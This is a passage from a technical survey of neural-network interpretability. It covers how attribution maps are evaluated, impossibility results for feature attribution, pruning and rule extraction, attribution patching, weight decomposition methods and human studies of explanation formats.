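| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

At this level, all three basic methods did worse than random choice. Hooker and colleagues write that this holds at every level of removal, but their results include exceptions. On Birdsnap, removing the 10% of pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy to 58.5%, compared with 60.1% when the pixels were chosen at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse than the basic methods on two of the datasets. On Food 101, removing its top 90% of pixels lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

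Part of the problem is that a strongly negative score puts a pixel at the bottom of the ranking even though the pixel may matter a great deal. Squaring the scores, without any averaging, made all three basic methods slightly better than random. They were still far behind SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects instead of scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues don't know why these two methods do so much better.

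One objection to ROAR is that retraining tests the data rather than the model. If someone deleted the collateral column from the bank's records and retrained the network, the new network could use the landline instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would rate collateral as unimportant, although the original network depends on it.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one they set out to explain, but they argue that a fall in accuracy very likely means the removed inputs were also informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs may have been useless or redundant. The researchers remove inputs in several steps because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant copy is gone.

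Their own demonstration of ROAR illustrates the objection. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which contain the signal, and fitted a linear model. They then removed inputs in the worst order, starting with the 12 that have no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they interpret as a flaw in the test. With retraining, it stayed level until only the four useful inputs were left. However, all 16 inputs also share a source of noise. The fitted model can use the other 12 to estimate this noise and subtract it from the signal, so it does rely on them, as the test without retraining indicated. ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model can do without them.

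ROAR is also biased towards blurry maps. A retrained network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so a ranking that removes whole regions has an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing the maps from its own method improved their score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that a map with less information about the model can score better than one with more, and finds that simple processing unrelated to the model often improves the score. The lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad is too large to dismiss, but it is better evidence that they find where an image's useful information is than that they describe how a particular network uses it.

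### Planting the right answer

All these tests require inferring which inputs matter. The alternative is to build a network for which the answer is known in advance. For example, a network trained to name the digit in the two-object images has to use the digit.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses a stronger test. The researchers train a network to give a chosen answer whenever a small trigger pattern appears in the image. The trigger is then the reason for that answer, so a good attribution map should highlight it.

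They found that the same method can do well or badly depending on its settings. Gradient methods consistently needed absolute values, which agrees with Hooker and colleagues' finding about squaring. Methods based on integration, such as integrated gradients, worked better on logits than on probabilities, while GradCAM and its relatives worked better on probabilities. The performance of plain gradients varied widely between logits and probabilities. A comparison that uses one setting for all methods may therefore reflect the setting as much as the methods.

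Tests with planted answers give the clearest evidence of whether a map can find a cause. But a planted trigger is small and sufficient on its own, while the reasons for an ordinary decision may be spread over the whole image or depend on a combination of features. A method that reliably finds triggers could still miss these reasons.

### An impossibility theorem

A better method might still pass all the tests so far. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can't reliably answer some questions. The paper considers how a model's output changes when one input varies within a limited range around its current value, such as whether more collateral would raise or lower the applicant's score.

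The theorem has four conditions:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output minus the (average) output at the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- **A distant baseline.** The baseline includes values outside the range in question, though still possible for the input.
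- **A rich class of models.** Whatever the behaviour within the range, some model in the class has that behaviour there and any suitable pattern of straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Integrated gradients satisfy the first two conditions. So does SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value. The proof constructs two models that behave differently but get the same scores. Suppose an applicant has a collateral score of 0.5, the baseline is 0 and the range in question runs from 0.4 to 0.6:

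1. Choose two opposite behaviours within the range. Model A's output rises at a rate of 2 as collateral increases, and model B's falls at a rate of 2.
2. Let both outputs depend on collateral alone. Linearity and completeness then give every other input a score of 0, so collateral's score must equal the whole difference between the output at 0.5 and the output at 0.
3. Choose the functions outside the range to make this difference the same. Model A is 2c everywhere, where c is the collateral score. Model B rises at a rate of 3 until c reaches 0.4, where it is 1.2, and then falls at a rate of 2. Both are 0 at c = 0 and 1 at c = 0.5.
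4. Every complete and linear method therefore gives collateral a score of 1 in both models. Anyone who sees only the scores must give the same answer for both, although more collateral helps in model A and hurts in model B.

If someone using these scores can recognise every rising model at least 80% of the time, there are falling models that they recognise at most 20% of the time. They could do equally well by ignoring the scores and guessing. The same argument works for any pair of behaviours, including "the output changes" and "the output stays the same". A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the input will raise the output, and a score of 0 doesn't guarantee that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

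Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem doesn't need very unusual models, although model B may be a worst case and trained networks may not behave like it. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, they give conditions under which the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

They also tested real networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and selected 20 test cases. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the true effect on the output. They checked whether the scores could predict which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME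 did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image result is less worrying than it sounds because the tests varied single pixels, and people usually look at whole regions of a map.

In related work cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, Fokkema and colleagues (2022) prove that methods whose scores change continuously with the input can give the wrong advice near a model's decision boundary, where the right advice switches direction.

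### What escapes the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because they behave the same way everywhere, so scores that depend on a distant baseline are still correct nearby. The plain gradient isn't complete, and the theorem doesn't apply to it for sufficiently small changes. In the collateral example, the gradient is 2 for model A and −2 for model B, which answers the question. For larger changes the gradient can fail. For example, it is 0 for a default that would lose the applicant the loan. The proof also assumes inputs that can take a range of values, so it doesn't apply directly to the four yes-or-no facts in the loan network.

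Querying the model repeatedly also works. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing an input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and the output never changes by more than L per unit of input. If they try n random values in the range, they never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a detection rate of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, would need about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

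### Which uses the evidence supports

The safest use of a gradient is to predict the effect of a small change to a continuous input, which is what it measures by definition. A map can also suggest what to investigate. If it highlights a watermark on an X-ray, an analyst can remove the watermark, run the network again and see whether the diagnosis changes. The results with two objects and planted triggers suggest that maps can often point to something worth checking. Analysts should be more careful when a map highlights nothing suspicious, because an input with a low score can still have a large effect.

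The evidence doesn't support using a ranking alone to tell a refused customer what to change, or to certify that a network ignores an input. Both depend on what the network would do if its inputs were different. On the loan network, four extra runs are enough to find out what happens when each fact changes by itself. A plausible map also doesn't show that a network reasons sensibly, since networks trained on random labels can produce plausible maps too.

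## Using the methods together

Researchers also combine these methods. They prune a network before extracting its rules, use gradients to decide what to prune, or split the weights into components and work out which ones the network needs for each input.

### Pruning before rule extraction

Removing a connection from a unit halves the number of input combinations that a rule search must consider. In the loan network, h1 has three inputs and eight combinations. Removing the landline connection, which has a weight of 0.1, leaves four. Reducing a unit from 20 inputs to five lowers the number from 1,048,576 to 32.

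González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) tried this with DeepRED in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*. DeepRED had recovered the rules for XOR with eight inputs from a sparsely connected, hand-built network. But when González and colleagues trained fully connected networks of the same shape, the extracted rules never classified more than half of the unseen inputs correctly.

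They therefore changed the networks before extracting rules. To make the weights sparse, they removed one connection at a time, starting where the fewest neighbouring connections had already been removed. After each removal they retrained the network, and they restored the connection if accuracy stayed more than 1% below its original level. To make the units behave like switches, they added a penalty that pushes activations towards −1 or 1.

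They tested this on 20 logical functions with 6 to 14 inputs. One function was true if x1, x3 and x5 were all true, or if x2 was true and x0, x3, x4 and x5 were all false. In the original network, the rules linking the inputs to the first hidden layer had 35 conditions. After both kinds of retraining, those rules had eight conditions and, together with the rules for later layers, reproduced the function exactly. A single unit in the second hidden layer was close to −1 when x1, x3 and x5 were true, and close to 1 when the other combination held.

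Pruning made the rules for each layer much more compact on most of the functions, without a substantial change in fidelity. But when González and colleagues allowed only one threshold per unit, rules from networks with sparse weights but no push towards −1 and 1 became much less accurate. Pruning seems to put more of the logic into each remaining unit, so one threshold can't separate all the cases the unit has to handle.

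Pruning also helped when the extraction could use only some of the inputs. With a quarter of them, the rules from pruned networks beat a decision tree trained directly on the same examples on 16 of the 20 functions. Rules from unpruned networks did not differ significantly from the tree. However, the networks had seen every input during training and pruning, so the test measures how well the rules recover what a network has learned. On eight-input XOR, which originally motivated the work, the rules were still no better than chance on inputs the extraction had not used.

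The other option is to leave the network unchanged and prune the rules extracted from it. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, trained a decision tree to imitate a network, turned each path through the tree into a rule, and then deleted some of the rules. They did this for a network that diagnoses breast cancer and for one that predicts diabetes from health surveys.

| Model | Accuracy, breast cancer | Accuracy, diabetes |
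|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Without the three rules that did most harm together | 92% (11 rules) | 73% (28 rules) |
| Rules with the most important features | 90% (5 rules) | 66% (11 rules) |
| Rules with the highest Shapley values | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

A rule's Shapley value measures how much it adds to the prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other rules. One rule for benign tumours dominates the breast cancer set, and removing it cuts accuracy to 36%. Eight of the 14 rules make almost no difference when removed one at a time.

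The accuracy of the shorter sets may be slightly overstated. The breast cancer accuracies after single removals are all consistent with a group of 171 cases, or 30% of the data, which suggests that the researchers chose the rules using the same cases they tested them on. Alsowail and colleagues also define fidelity but don't report a figure for it. If the network is right 77% of the time and the rules 73%, the two could agree on anywhere from 50% to 96% of cases. The eight rules may be a reasonable model of diabetes, but their accuracy doesn't show that they explain the network.

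### Relevance as a pruning score

Methods that rank inputs can also rank units for removal. With layer-wise relevance propagation, a unit's score is the total relevance it receives over a sample of inputs, and the units with the lowest scores are removed first.

The scores depend on the sample. On the bank's records, which contain no past defaults, pruning by relevance would delete h2 first, and selecting inputs by their averaged gradients would discard the input for past defaults. Magnitude pruning would be unlikely to start with h2, because two of its three weights are among the largest in the network.

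Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, scored units on ten images per class and averaged the results over four datasets and three types of network. Removing 30% of the units by relevance lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, removing 50% lowered it by about 20, and removing 70% lowered it by almost 40. They write that networks can lose 80–85% of their units with minimal damage, but this is true only in some cases, mainly for vision transformers. Their averages also don't include magnitude or random pruning, so we can't tell from them whether relevance was a better guide than either.

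Bauvin and colleagues made that comparison, without retraining. The table uses their measure of accuracy retained across all levels of pruning, where higher is better. For the last row, they measured each unit's effect directly by disconnecting it, but ranked the units only once.

| Score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 | 19.8 | 34.2 |
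| Magnitude | 26.0 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 40.1 |
| Relevance propagation | 65.6 | 18.2 | not available | 36.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 44.0 |
| Direct disconnection | 49.5 | 42.3 | 28.7 | 38.5 |

Relevance works very well on ResNet-18, which sorted small images into ten classes, but worse than random choice on ResNet-50. Bauvin and colleagues suggest that some of these scores are too specific to individual classes to capture a unit's role in a large network. Direct measurement isn't always better, because it tests one unit at a time, while pruning removes many, and the remaining units may depend on each other in new ways. The full method described earlier reduces this problem by deleting units as it goes.

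### Attribution patching

Researchers looking for circuits in language models face the same choice between measuring an effect and estimating it. To measure it with activation patching, they run the model on a normal input and on a counterfactual one, such as the same sentence with a different name. They then repeat the normal run with one part's activation replaced by its value from the counterfactual run, and record how the output changes.

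This takes a separate run for every part or connection. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections between the main parts of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, at about 10,000. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). For a single part, the formula in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, is

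estimated effect = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a is the part's normal activation, a′ is its counterfactual activation and m is a measure of the model's performance. The result estimates how far m falls when a′ replaces a. For a connection, a and a′ are the outputs of the earlier part, and the derivative is with respect to the input of the later part. To estimate the effect of setting a part to 0, we set a′ to 0, which gives the gradient times the activation.

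The first derivative of one output for one input is informative because it usually isn't close to 0, unlike the first derivative of the training loss in Optimal Brain Damage.

For the approved loan applicant, h1 is 1.1 and its derivative is 2, so the estimated effect of ablating it is 2.2, which is exactly right. The estimates for the connections into the hidden units have the same errors as the plain gradient. They give 3.8 instead of 2.2 if the counterfactual applicant has no collateral, and 0 instead of 2.7 if the counterfactual applicant has a past default.

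Large models have the same problem. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head by a factor of 4.4. The head belongs to the circuit that retrieves the right name in sentences about two people, like the ones with Mary and John. The paper corrects the estimate with second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes with the activation.

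In one test, GPT-2 had to complete a year so that it came after an earlier one. The five heads that attribution patching ranked highest overlapped by 70.1% with the top five from direct patching. The correction raised the overlap to 83.2%, while averaging gradients over ten points along a path, as in integrated gradients, gave 73.0%. In five further comparisons, the correction gained between 1.4 and 7.7 percentage points. The correction wouldn't help with the default in the loan network, because a ReLU network has no curvature within a region. Averaging along the path would give the correct 2.7 there.

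*MIB* tests whether such estimates lead to good circuits. Researchers rank the connections, keep a growing share k of them, and calculate how much of the full model's performance on a task each circuit C_k retains. The benchmark calls this share faithfulness, and it can exceed 1 if the circuit omits parts that normally work against the right answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the two summary scores as

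CPR = ∫₀¹ faithfulness(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness(C_k)| dk

A high CPR means that circuits perform well, and a low CMD means that they perform like the full model. If faithfulness is 1.2 for half of the circuit sizes and 0.8 for the other half, CPR is 1.0, as it would be if every circuit matched the full model, but CMD is 0.2. CMD is therefore the better guide for someone who wants an explanation.

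The two best attribution methods in the original benchmark were attribution patching for connections and a version that uses integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaces the gradient in both with relevance propagation and reports that this also works well for connections between large parts of a model. In a competition based on the benchmark, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) improved how connections are chosen after scoring (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*). They kept connections whose scores were consistent across resampled data, favoured strongly positive scores, and chose the whole set together instead of adding one connection at a time. Their circuits were more faithful on several tasks and models.

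The second-order correction also improved circuits on the benchmark. The main exception was Gemma-2-2B on the task involving two names. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains its scores instead of computing them from a formula. Its rankings differ from those of the gradient methods mainly in the layers of ordinary units, which suggests that attention heads are easier to rank.

*Beyond Patching* points out that using the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's as the measure m directly optimises the score researchers later use to judge the circuit. This is sensible for finding circuits, but it makes the score a less independent check on them.

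### Splitting the weights into components

Pruning and patching both work with the network's existing parts, whereas parameter decomposition looks for new ones by writing the weights as a sum of components. The aim is for each input to need only a few of these components.

The two units a = collateral + default and b = collateral − default, from the earlier discussion of pruning, show why this might help. Each unit mixes two facts, but we can write the weight matrix as a sum:

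| | Collateral | Default | | Collateral component | Default component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into a | 1 | 1 | = | (1, 0) | + (0, 1) |
| Weights into b | 1 | −1 | = | (1, 0) | + (0, −1) |

Each component now deals with one fact, even though neither unit does. For an applicant without a default, removing the default component changes nothing.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method that searches for such components automatically. In their attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each component P_c is a list as long as the network's full list of parameters θ*, so it can span several layers. Training has three aims:

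- **Faithfulness.** The components must add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ* and the sum of all P_c. This is a narrower meaning of "faithfulness" than the usual one.
- **Minimality.** For each input, the method estimates every component's importance from the gradient, much as attribution patching does. It runs the network with only the most important components and penalises any difference from the original output.
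- **Simplicity.** Each component should have a low rank, meaning that it reads and writes along few directions. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, measures one weighted combination of its inputs and passes it on in one fixed pattern. The loss adds up |λ|^p over the components in use, where the λ's are a matrix's singular values (the strengths of its separate directions) and p is below 1.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose correct components they already knew. One compressed many input features into fewer units, another computed more functions than it had units, and a third spread each function over several layers. APD found the expected components with small errors. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so the method is impractical for large models. The researchers also say that its sensitivity to training settings and its gradient estimates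 need improvement.

### From random to adversarial ablation

Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (2025), requires less computation. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. For each input, a second neural network now estimates the importance of every subcomponent as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number m between g and 1 and trains the resulting network to match the original output. It therefore leaves a subcomponent with g = 1 unchanged, but can shrink one with g = 0 by any amount or remove it.

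Random scaling is a stricter test than deleting all the unimportant subcomponents together. Suppose a decomposition of the loan network included one component that adds 5 to y for applicants with a landline and another that subtracts 5 for the same applicants. If we always deleted the two together, y would stay the same and both would seem unimportant. Scaling them separately would change y, showing that they do affect the output.

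Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extend this approach with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which uses random multipliers but also uses gradients to search for the multipliers that damage the output most. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important too often, because even a rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs. It might do one when its input is strongly positive and another when its input is strongly negative.

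VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents in use across the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1%, were important at any one position in the text. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it had the same loss.

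| Subcomponents | Loss | Perplexity | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All kept | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones scaled at random | 2.84 | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 12% |

A model reduced to its "important" subcomponents is no better than the original was after 12% of its training, even though the differences in loss look small. The only similar figure that Bushnaq and colleagues found is comparable, at 10% for a sparse autoencoder in a single layer of GPT-4. They split every layer rather than one, but their model is far smaller than GPT-4.

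The subcomponents can describe computations that cross the usual boundaries, and many of those in the attention layers span several heads. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, traces two paths to the word "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One carries gender information forward from "princess", and the other detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns such as "her".

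The researchers also found a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ":)". When they changed its output to favour the letter "o", the model predicted shocked faces. The edit needed no training, and its side effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, although fine-tuning performed somewhat better. The edit's result is stronger evidence of what the subcomponent does than a plausible description, because the researchers predicted the result before making the edit.

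### Sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also split weight matrices into rank-one pieces, but with a different aim. They approximate a matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, that are mostly zeros:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over sample activations h, with at most K non-zero entries in A and B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit between the layer's inputs and outputs. The limit on non-zero entries means each unit connects to few inputs and few outputs. A layer that connects 100 inputs to 100 outputs with equal weights has 10,000 connections, but sending everything through one new unit takes only 200.

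This objective doesn't require a unit to matter on only a few inputs, and the method uses no second network to select units. It therefore needs less than 1% of the data that the trained alternatives used. A variant needs no data because it approximates the weights instead of their effect on sample activations.

Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small and in four Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. They ranked the new units by gradient-based attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones and held the others at their average activation. To reach a given level of performance on a task, their circuits needed fewer connections than circuits built from the alternatives. The comparison seems fair because the replacements compared had almost the same loss before pruning. A control using exact factorisations without zeros showed that the advantage comes from sparse connections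 rather than from factorising the matrix.

VPD in its original form didn't match the original model closely enough for this comparison, so Yan and colleagues had to use a version that reconstructs each layer's outputs instead of the model's predictions. When they replaced all 48 attention and ordinary weight matrices in GPT-2 Small together, errors built up from layer to layer, and the factors needed further training. Counting connections also doesn't show whether people can interpret the new units.

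### Whether the components belong to the network

A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the training objective has to choose among them. A sceptic can argue that the components reflect this choice more than they reflect the network. Take a layer that passes two inputs through unchanged. One decomposition has a component for each input. Another has a component for the part the inputs share and one for the part in which they differ:

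(1, 0; 0, 1) = (½, ½; ½, ½) + (½, −½; −½, ½)

where each semicolon starts a new row. If only one input is ever active at a time, training will favour a component per input, because each case then needs only one. If the inputs are always equal or always opposite, it will favour the other pair for the same reason. The network's weights are identical in both cases.

This dependence on the data is partly intentional, since Braun and colleagues want to describe what a network uses on the kind of inputs it was trained on. But it limits what an auditor can conclude. The bank's records contain no defaults, so nothing in training would favor separating the weights that handle defaults from anything else the network doesn't use on those records.

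Choosing the losses also takes judgement. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they are not confident their penalties are the best choice, and that calling components the network's "ground truth" mechanisms assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. An account of the components alone doesn't explain how the network that predicts importance selects them for each input.

Bushnaq and colleagues' own adversarial test gives the sceptic the most support. They measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from the original ones, using a divergence that is 0 when the two are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers and 25.3 after 160 steps, even though the search could only change subcomponents that VPD had labelled wholly or partly unimportant. They argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but accept that the decomposition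 is "clearly not at all robust" to searches of this length.

The comparison with transcoders, which imitate a layer using many units of which few are active at once, also depends on the training objective. VPD balanced accuracy and sparsity better when each method used its usual training. It had no clear lead when both were trained on the same objectives, although it held up better on objectives it hadn't been trained on. The toy networks and the emoticon edit are evidence that the components are more than a by-product of training, but they don't show that a language model has one correct set of components.

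Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether networks can be decomposed, by which they mean splitting a classifier into models that are each responsible for certain classes. These models must be smaller than the original, have limited overlap, and together give the same answers as the original near its decision boundary, where a slight change to the input can change the class.

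A simplified network can agree with the original on ordinary test cases but disagree on other inputs. The loan network rounded to steps of 0.5 agrees with the original on all 16 applicants. But if income and collateral can be scored anywhere from 0 to 1, an applicant with 0.8 for both and no landline or default gets y = 0.1 from the original and −0.1 from the rounded version, so only the original approves the loan.

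Lee and colleagues searched for such cases by focusing on inputs whose top classes had similar scores. Transformers for language tasks mostly kept their boundaries when split, while image classifiers often didn't. The researchers suggest that many visual tasks may be inherently hard to divide, which would make it harder to explain an image classifier one class at a time. But the weights of a network that fails their test could still split into useful components, because a component doesn't have to belong to a class.

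## What people can do with a small model, a rule list or a ranking

The tests described so far compare an explanation with the network. An explanation can pass all of them and still not help the person reading it, so other researchers run experiments with readers and measure three abilities. For example, an explanation of a loan network might make a loan officer better at predicting the network's decisions, at noticing its mistakes, or at deciding when to follow its advice and when to overrule it. Improving one of these abilities often leaves the others unchanged and sometimes makes them worse.

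Predicting the model's answers is the easiest use of an explanation to measure. In a forward simulation task, participants look at a case and guess the model's answer, whether or not they agree with it. In a counterfactual task, they change the case to get a different answer from the model, as a customer who has been refused would need to do.

### Rules and weights side by side

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two formats. The researchers trained one small network to grade wine and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, each from six measurements. They showed 340 lay people online either a decision tree, a list of linear weights or a random mixture of both. The tree and the weights were simple stand-ins for the network, not translations of its units. The researchers chose cases on which each stand-in agreed with the network 90% of the time,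 so differences in the results should mostly come from how people read the two formats. Participants made 40 predictions, then tried 40 times to reverse an answer by changing one measurement.

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the mushroom network, explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the wine network, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the wine network's answer | 26.8% | 43.6% |

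Guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first two rows. People could follow the rules easily but had trouble remembering them. When they could not see the tree, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. People who had learned from weights did about as well without them as with them.

Earlier sessions in which 24 students thought aloud as they worked suggest why. Several students given weights skipped the arithmetic and remembered only which measurements counted for or against an answer, which is enough for a rough guess. Mistakes matter more with a tree, because using the wrong threshold can lead down the wrong branch. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72.

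The same precision may have made it harder for people to reverse the network's answer. Those with rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold they remembered. But that threshold comes from the tree, and the network's answer may change at a different value. Most attempts on the wine data failed even with weights. On the mushroom data, neither format had a significant advantage in this task.

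The better format therefore depends on the data and the task. The mushroom data were less linear, which suits a tree, and the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that also disagree, with rules doing better in some and weights in others.

People's opinions favour rules a little more clearly. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants found rules more satisfying and easier to understand than feature importance or counterfactual examples, but no format significantly changed their confidence in their decisions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) collected comments on four explanation formats. Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and 12 complained that the rules lacked reasoning.

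In a small evaluation of *XALIGN* (2026), a tool that displays attribution scores alongside extracted rules, experts read the scores easily but found it harder to relate them to the rules. This was hardest for a meteorology data expert who knew less about explanation methods. All of the experts could see which inputs mattered, but not how the inputs combined to produce a prediction. Gradients on the loan network don't show this either, since they can't distinguish "and" from "or".

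### Longer rules and new terms

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes an experiment on what makes a rule set hard to use. Participants read invented rules about an alien and checked answers against them. Some rule sets defined a new term and used it in later rules. For example, "windy" meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing. The researchers varied the number of lines, the length of each line, the number of new terms and how often a condition appeared.

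In one study, longer explanations, repeated variables and additional terms all made people slower and less satisfied. The study had 100 participants, according to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). This supports using size as a rough measure of comprehensibility, but a slow reader may still get the right answer.

In unit-by-unit rule extraction, each hidden unit is in effect a new term, which the final rules can either keep or replace with its definition. The loan policy can be written as "if h1 and not h2, then approve", with h1 and h2 defined separately, or as "if income and collateral and not default, then approve". The second version is better here, but in a larger network, replacing every unit with its definition can produce a huge number of rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019),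 a later version of the alien study, therefore compares rule sets that name a recurring combination with rule sets that write it out each time. The researchers expected names to save time compared with long clauses.

### Predicting a model from scores and heat maps

In a separate study of attribution scores, *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) assigned 335 lay people to three groups. One group saw no explanation, one saw unsigned scores that showed only how strongly each input supported the answer, and one saw signed scores for and against it. Each case had five inputs, and the scores came from LIME or SHAP. While the scores were visible, people with signed scores predicted the model's answers significantly better than those without an explanation, and marginally better than those with unsigned scores. People who had trained with either kind of score also tended to keep an advantage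 after the scores were removed.

The researchers inferred each person's strategy by fitting models of reasoning to their answers. When people saw signed scores, everyone whose answers weren't essentially random seemed to add up the bars for each side. When they saw unsigned scores, 22–35% of sessions matched a strategy that ignored the scores, and 3–7% matched one that treated the scores as if they were the input values. A ranking by absolute value, which discards the signs of a gradient, may therefore lead to the same misreadings.

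Being able to add up the bars, however, is weak evidence that someone understands the model. For the approved loan applicant, integrated gradients give income 1.155 and collateral 1.045. Adding these to the baseline output of −0.5 gives 1.7, so anyone can work out that the bank approves the loan without learning that it requires both income and collateral. Asking people to make predictions after the scores are removed is a better test. In that test, only 32–65% of people trained on signed scores still seemed to estimate and add contributions, and the rest relied on a few inputs that seemed important in general.

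None of these participants saw gradients. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared four attribution methods and found input gradients the least helpful, but they used simulated participants based on the fitted strategies, so this finding is a hypothesis to test on people.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked how accurate a heat map has to be. They showed wavy curves overlaid with heat maps to 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree. A planted peak or valley determined each curve's class and was hidden among random ones of similar size. A fully correct map marked the planted section, and the less correct maps were shifted to one side. The study used no trained network, so the researchers knew exactly how correct each map was. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants classified 20 more without it, then described the pattern they thought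 the AI used.

| Correctness of the map | Prediction accuracy | Difference from 100%, in standard deviations | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −0.31 (inconclusive) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

When the maps were 70% correct, people on average did little better than chance, and making the maps worse hardly lowered their scores further. With fully correct maps, some people predicted very well and others stayed near 50%, while with maps that were 70% correct or less, nobody scored above 75%. Better maps thus increased the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than helping everyone a little.

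Even a perfect map showed participants only where to look, and they still had to discover that peaks and valleys mattered. Some predicted the model's output well but described the wrong pattern, so predicting what a model will do and explaining why are partly separate skills.

Results for photographs are less clear. Baer and colleagues cite a study by Colin and colleagues in which participants learned to predict image classifiers' outputs from saliency maps. Maps with better faithfulness scores did not reliably improve the participants' predictions, and on some datasets they were associated with worse ones. The methods also differed in how sparse and complex their maps looked, which could have obscured any benefit. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants often classified images correctly despite poor maps, presumably because they could recognise the objects themselves.

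### A clear model and its mistakes

The most thorough experiments on small models used linear regression rather than pruned networks. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the four experiments, which involved 3,800 lay people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some could see the model's coefficients, and others saw a black box. For ordinary apartments, all versions of the model gave the same prices after rounding.

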